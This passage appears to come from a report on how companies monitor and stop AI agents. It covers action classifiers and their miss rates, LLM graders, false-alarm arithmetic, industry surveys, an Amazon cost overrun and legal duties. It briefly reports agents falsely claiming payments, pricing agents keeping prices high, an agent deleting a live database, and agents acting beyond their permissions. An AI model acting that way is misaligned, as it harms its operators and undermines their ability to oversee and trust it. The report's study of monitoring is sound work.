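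A positive result shows that something changed but not whether the change matters, because even a change too small to affect any claim can set off the alarm. A sensible response is to run the company's own fixed questions immediately instead of waiting for the weekly run.

### Hard rules on actions

A hard rule is a limit that an ordinary program enforces before an action happens. For example, a payment system might reject any refund larger than the price paid, whatever reason the agent gives. Such rules do not depend on a model's judgement, so they give the same result every time for the same input.

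A hard rule, such as delayed deletion, doesn't protect against damage it doesn't cover, such as overwritten records. A rule that allows a named program can be even riskier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of its command-line coding agent had allowed it to run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can run almost any instruction. A user who allowed Python to avoid requests about harmless scripts had therefore also approved scripts that delete files.

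Many useful limits also need judgement. A program can easily check whether a refund exceeds $200, but not whether a customer's story justifies it.

### Checks on each step

A check after a step compares the step's result with what should have happened. If an agent reports that it has refunded $40, a program can look up the payment and confirm the amount and the recipient. Such a lookup would expose the false claims about payments that agents made in the simulated vending market. It would not show whether the customer deserved a refund.

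Checking an agent's actions before they run can prevent damage. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews any action with serious potential for harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first stage allows or flags each action, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions in more detail. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

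| Test of the classifier | Source of the actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | Real work | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | Real work | 17% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not given |
| Later version | Dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% | Not given |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also missed more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is based on only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of changes.

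The planted commands came from a study in which 1,053 paid testers each had to approve or reject one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so engineers on a live system might be more careful.

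BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harsher test, with permitted and forbidden targets deliberately placed side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). The figures for the types of action that the classifier reviews imply that 51 of the 142 never reached it, because Claude Code allows some actions, including edits inside the project folder, without this check. The classifier blocked 27 of the other 91. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, since the test used unusually ambiguous cases. A company should therefore test such a check on actions from its own work.

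### Grading by a second model

A grading model, often called an LLM judge, scores an answer or a whole run against written criteria. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* describes such grading as the most widespread way to monitor the quality of language-model applications. It can check things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question.

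A grader's results depend heavily on its instructions. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reviewed code eight times, and a defect counted as found if any review reported it. The model found 33 of 110 defects. When told to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover, it found 67, but the share of correct code it wrongly rejected rose by 20.7 percentage points, which the researchers considered too many false alarms for a product.

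The grader can change too. It usually runs on a hosted model, so a provider's update may lower every score while the product stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of old answers scored by humans and regularly rescoring them with the grader. If the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones changes, the grader has probably changed. If the gap stays the same but the scores for new answers fall, the product or its customers have probably changed.

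The same paper shows how constant checking can produce false alarms. It tested a common practice in which a company compares the grader's recent scores with human ones after every new answer and raises an alarm if a gap at least as large would occur by chance only 5% of the time. This gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. With a 5% risk at each check, 27 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time. Real checks overlap, so this calculation is not exact, but a company that checks continuously needs a method designed for repeated checks.

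*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu et al., 2025) recommends that banks always have people review a sample of the grader's results to estimate how often the grader is wrong. It also recommends that the monitoring plan state the acceptable limits and what the bank will do when a system exceeds them. Otherwise, staff have to decide whether an alarm matters after it has gone off, when they may be under pressure to keep the system running.

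An agent's results still need checking even when its reasoning has been read, since pricing agents kept prices high while other models found little in their reasoning to distinguish them. A grader from a different provider may still share some of the agent's errors. Each grade also requires a model call, so *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses a grader only for runs that a cheaper alarm has already flagged.

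### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, one in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches nine or ten of the ten harmful actions and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

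If *r* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,s}{r\,s+(1-r)\,f}$$

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
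| 0.001% | 10 | About half |

If a person needs two minutes to review an alarm, 10,000 alarms take 333 hours, and tired reviewers may still miss the real ones.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the second catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If it checks every alert from the first, it cuts about 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and leaves eight or nine real ones. It removes far fewer false alarms if both detectors run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

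Another solution is to check fewer actions. If only 10,000 of the million actions are irreversible, and all ten harmful ones are among them, the original detector produces about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. Claude Code similarly lets the agent read files without running the classifier. When the classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so most false alarms don't interrupt anyone.

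Very low error rates are hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that a detector flags no more than 0.001% of harmless actions, a company would have to test it on about 300,000 of them with no false alarms. Real examples of harmful actions are even harder to find, so companies usually have to invent some. Tests on invented examples show whether a detector recognises known dangers, but they give a poor estimate of how often it will miss a real one.

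### What detection cannot settle

Statistical comparison with an agent's record flags good new solutions as well as new mistakes. When the wholesaler's agent sends an urgent delivery by taxi for the first time, the comparison can show that this is unusual, but not whether the owner will be pleased. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest two levels of response. A moderate departure from the record goes to a human reviewer while the agent keeps working, and a large or unresolved one takes the agent offline until it passes its tests again.

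After approving a new solution, the company has to add it to the baseline, or the same alarm will keep returning. But a baseline that updates itself can hide a gradual change, just as frequent upgrades can hide a habit like the goblins. A refund rate that rose by half a percentage point a month would go from 10% to 16% in a year without ever differing much from the previous month's. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn. A company can keep two baselines, a recent one to find sudden changes and the original to find slow ones.

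Monitoring trends cannot prevent a single irreversible action. PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds, whereas the running total in the refund example needed days of data. Only a control applied before the action, such as a hard rule, a check on the step or a narrower permission, could have prevented the deletion. Logs can still show how often an agent attempts such actions, if the company records blocked attempts.

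Behaviour can also be normal at every step but wrong as a whole. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $1,000 per order without approval and orders twelve machines separately at $900 each. Every order complies with the rule, so a grader that reads one order at a time would find nothing wrong. A limit on total spending per supplier or per week would stop the agent after the first few orders, but the company has to decide in advance which totals to watch.

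The same problem arises between components. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, describe systems in which a search tool, a memory and a model each report success while information gets lost between them. They propose measuring how strongly each message influences the next. When they replaced messages in recorded conversations with others from the same conversation, the measured influence fell by 87% to 92%. However, the recordings contained no real faults, and the researchers did not measure how often the method raises false alarms.

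## What companies can see and stop today

Few companies in late 2026 can reliably catch an AI agent doing something unexpected and stop it in time. The evidence comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell security or monitoring software. These vendors benefit when buyers worry about AI agents, and they define an incident so differently that their headline percentages are hard to compare.

### How many companies have seen unintended actions

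Salt Security, which sells API protection, released a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals on 13 October 2026, ITmedia reported. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent in their organisation took an action in the past year that nobody had intended, expected or authorised. Of these, more than half reported an unauthorised transaction or call to an outside system, and more than four in ten reported that an agent had changed or deleted data.

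Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications, APIs and agents. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. These were the 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and the 36% who reported a near miss, which somebody caught before it did material harm. EMA did not break the effects down by type or severity.

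Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a press release from a company that sells agent-management software, gives a figure of 52% from a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. The email-security company IRONSCALES reports 77% among 501 American IT and cybersecurity professionals. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

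| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IRONSCALES | An agent or AI tool acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content | 77% |
| IRONSCALES | The same, confirmed cases only | 57% |
| EMA | An agent acted outside its scope or access, including near misses | 65% |
| EMA | The same, with a measurable effect | 29% |
| Gravitee | A security or privacy incident involving an agent | 52% |
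| Salt Security | A confirmed or suspected action that was unintended, unexpected or unauthorised | 49.8% |

### Why the rates differ and what they leave out

Leaving out near misses cuts EMA's rate by more than half, so the definition matters more than which companies are surveyed. Salt Security's *Salt expands Agentic Detection and Response with LLM runtime and prompt security* uses an especially broad definition, covering any agent action that the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". A dispatch agent that sent a parcel by taxi because every van was out would count, even if its owner was pleased with the result. The page then summarises the result as half of organisations having had an AI do something they did not authorise, which treats suspected incidents and welcome surprises as confirmed breaches.

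Cequence Security's summary of EMA's survey, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, also changes the meaning of a result. It states that 31% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that never reached production, and 31% of respondents gave one of those answers. The figure is therefore a share of companies and covers only their stalled pilots.

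Chance probably explains little of the gap between EMA's 65% and Salt's 49.8%, since random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about seven and five percentage points. None of these surveys can show how often agents misbehave, because they count companies instead of actions. If each agent had a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with ten agents would have about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 150 agents about 78%. Gravitee found that the share of organisations running more than 150 agents had risen from 7% to 16% since its April report. Incident rates per company could therefore rise even if each agent stayed as reliable as before.

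Companies can also report only the incidents they notice. Suppose unintended actions occur at 80% of banks and 80% of retailers, but 75% of the affected banks notice them, compared with 40% of the affected retailers. A survey would find incidents at 60% of banks and 32% of retailers, and the retailers would look safer. Better detection may explain why financial companies in Gravitee's survey had both the strongest controls and the highest rate of reported incidents, at 66%, or they may give their agents riskier work.

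The surveys miss much of the behaviour described in earlier sections because of whom they asked. In EMA's survey, 91% of respondents worked in technology functions. They would know about a deleted database but might never hear that a support chatbot had invented a refund rule, and they could not know that a pricing agent had stopped competing. Most of the surveys also covered only large organisations, which excludes companies like PocketOS.

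### Knowing what normal looks like

Abnormal AI, which sells security software that looks for unusual behaviour, surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% could not establish safe baselines for agents.

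The 46% and 43.6% figures probably come from different questions. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half of respondents rated their organisation "not at all effective" at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, which matches the 46%. Respondents also said that the difficulty of defining normal activity was an obstacle to baselining in general, which may be the source of the 43.6%.

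About two in five respondents rated their organisation very or extremely effective at the same task, which leaves only about one in seven in between. Either companies differ greatly or respondents had different ideas of what a baseline is. The second explanation fits the finding that, although 87% said baselining was mostly or fully in operation, only about half kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Much of what they called baselining evidently concerned people.

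A security team can partly predict which systems a person will use from that person's job. But an agent may open a system that the person who assigned its task never uses, and it may exist only for that task. One security chief gave Help Net Security the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a company can create and discard. The team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. Even a complete log may show only that an agent opened a file, so the team also needs to know the agent's assignment to judge whether it had a reason to open it. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI advised companies to list their agents and give each one an owner who defines its normal behaviour.

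Companies often don't clearly assign responsibility for monitoring AI. Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary that sells software for monitoring IT systems, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff for a report published on 20 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined responsibility for monitoring AI, while 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible for it.

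In the same survey, 85% of respondents considered it important to see when an AI system hallucinates, and 58% said their organisation could monitor this effectively. This self-reported 58% may well be too high, because a company that misses an invented answer has no reason to doubt its monitoring. Most respondents (86%) said AI had sped up the detection of IT or security problems, while 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because staff had to double-check what the agents reported.

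### Tracing and stopping an agent

A company that suspects an agent has done something wrong needs to find out what the agent did and stop it from doing more. The surveys covered both abilities. For the second-to-last row, the Cloud Security Alliance asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope.

| Ability | Share of organisations | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Easily produce a complete record of an agent's last 30 days | At most 54% | EMA |
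| Reconstruct everything an agent did yesterday within minutes | 15.7% | Salt Security |
| Fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago | About 12.5% | Gravitee |
| Detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32% | EMA |
| Automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% | Salt Security |
| Automatically block an out-of-scope action | 11% | Cloud Security Alliance |
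| Revoke an agent's access within an hour | 6% | Gravitee |

Differences in the samples and the tasks may explain why 32% could contain an action within minutes but only 6% could revoke an agent's access within an hour. Containing an action may only mean rejecting one request, whereas revoking access means withdrawing the credentials that the agent uses, which other programs or people may also depend on.

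Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports on a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, which found that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. If an agent deletes a table, the deletion may be logged as the engineer's, and cancelling the token could lock the engineer out as well. Organisations took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials. Forty per cent of organisations, and 46% of those in finance, had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions.

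In the Alliance's survey, 11% said they block out-of-scope actions automatically. Another 38% said such an action requires human approval, which can prevent harm just as well if the reviewer is paying attention. A further 24% said only that the action must be logged.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 54.5% of respondents to EMA's survey needed hours and manual work to contain an out-of-scope action. A response that slow would not have saved PocketOS's database. Only 34% of respondents checked whether an agent was authorised when it tried to act.

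A few developers of AI models monitor their own agents far more closely. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its most capable model reviewed 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that more serious cases reached a human within 30 minutes.

### Amazon's $1.8 million overspend

A company can miss unexpected behaviour even when detecting it only requires comparing spending with a budget. Amazon used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. The system failed after spending had reached $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months. Jacobs took these details from a Financial Times report on Amazon's internal discussions, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*.

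If the $1.8 million was the total cost, the budget was about $187,500, since an overrun of 860% means spending 9.6 times the budget. At an even pace over five months, the project would have spent about $12,000 a day and used up its budget in the third week. A spending limit that stopped the work at that point would have saved about $1.6 million, without anyone having to judge the quality of the model's answers.

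Jacobs lists misconfigured and unchecked systems as general causes of such costs, but does not say what went wrong in this project. The model may have used far more text per listing than expected, or somebody may have underestimated the job. Either way, the $1.8 million would have been hard to notice in Amazon's total figures, because it is about 0.001% of the company's quarterly revenue of more than $180 billion. It would have stood out only against a limit set for the project itself.

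In two other projects, a financial auditing tool generated about $541,000 in unexpected costs, and an effort to speed up deliveries cost an extra $134,000 over more than two weeks before staff caught the problem. Senior engineers called such mistakes "catastrophically expensive" and said similar ones in conventional systems had been "trivially cheap". A conventional program that repeats a step too often may waste a little computing time, but a company is charged for every repeated call to a hosted model.

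Amazon objected that these were small, isolated examples that did not represent how its teams use AI. That is plausible, since no one has published how many of its AI projects stayed within budget. Engineers were working on automatic limits and real-time tracking of costs. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, adds that Amazon's own cloud business sells tools for controlling such costs.

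### A retreat from unreviewed changes

In the summer of 2026, some companies became warier of letting agents change live systems without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already allowed some changes based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August, the share was 56%.

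The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% who were working towards doing so. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. These figures are clearer evidence of a change in plans than in practice, because they do not measure whether any company withdrew a permission it had already given.

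The surveys also questioned different, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, with 140 respondents in August. More of the August group made the final decisions on AI purchases, but that does not explain the fall, since the share dropped from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers alone. However, use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Few products nearly double their share of large companies that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways, which may also explain part of the apparent fall.

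In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release said that at least one agent or feature had passed those tests in the past year and then caused a failure that customers saw. When asked which reliability investment would grow most, 30% chose human review, though more review will help only if reviewers have time to read what they approve. Another 26% chose monitoring of live systems.

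### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main monitoring duties to uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, judging a person's creditworthiness, and pricing life or health insurance. So a generative model that ranks job applicants can fall under these duties, but one that answers questions about parcel deliveries normally does not.

Article 26 of the Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to assign competent people to oversee it. The company must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can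 interrupt them. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale.

The Act originally set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like those above, so companies need to confirm which date applies.

US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011, known as SR 11-7. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, it centres on whether a model's design is sound, whether its results are good, and whether the bank keeps monitoring it in use. They describe a process in which the developers test a model first, and a separate validation team then repeats some of the tests and examines the monitoring plan before the model goes into use. That team later reviews the monitoring itself.

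The guidance is older than today's generative models. In 2025, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed extending it to these models, with extra tests for hallucination and offensive language. Their proposal is not a supervisor's ruling, so a bank should check which guidance now applies and whether it covers generative AI.

Many companies would struggle to meet strict record-keeping rules. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done in the previous 30 days, a shorter period than the Act's six months. In Gravitee's surveys, the share of technology leaders who believed that current regulation covers the risks of agents fell from 40% to 26% in about six months.
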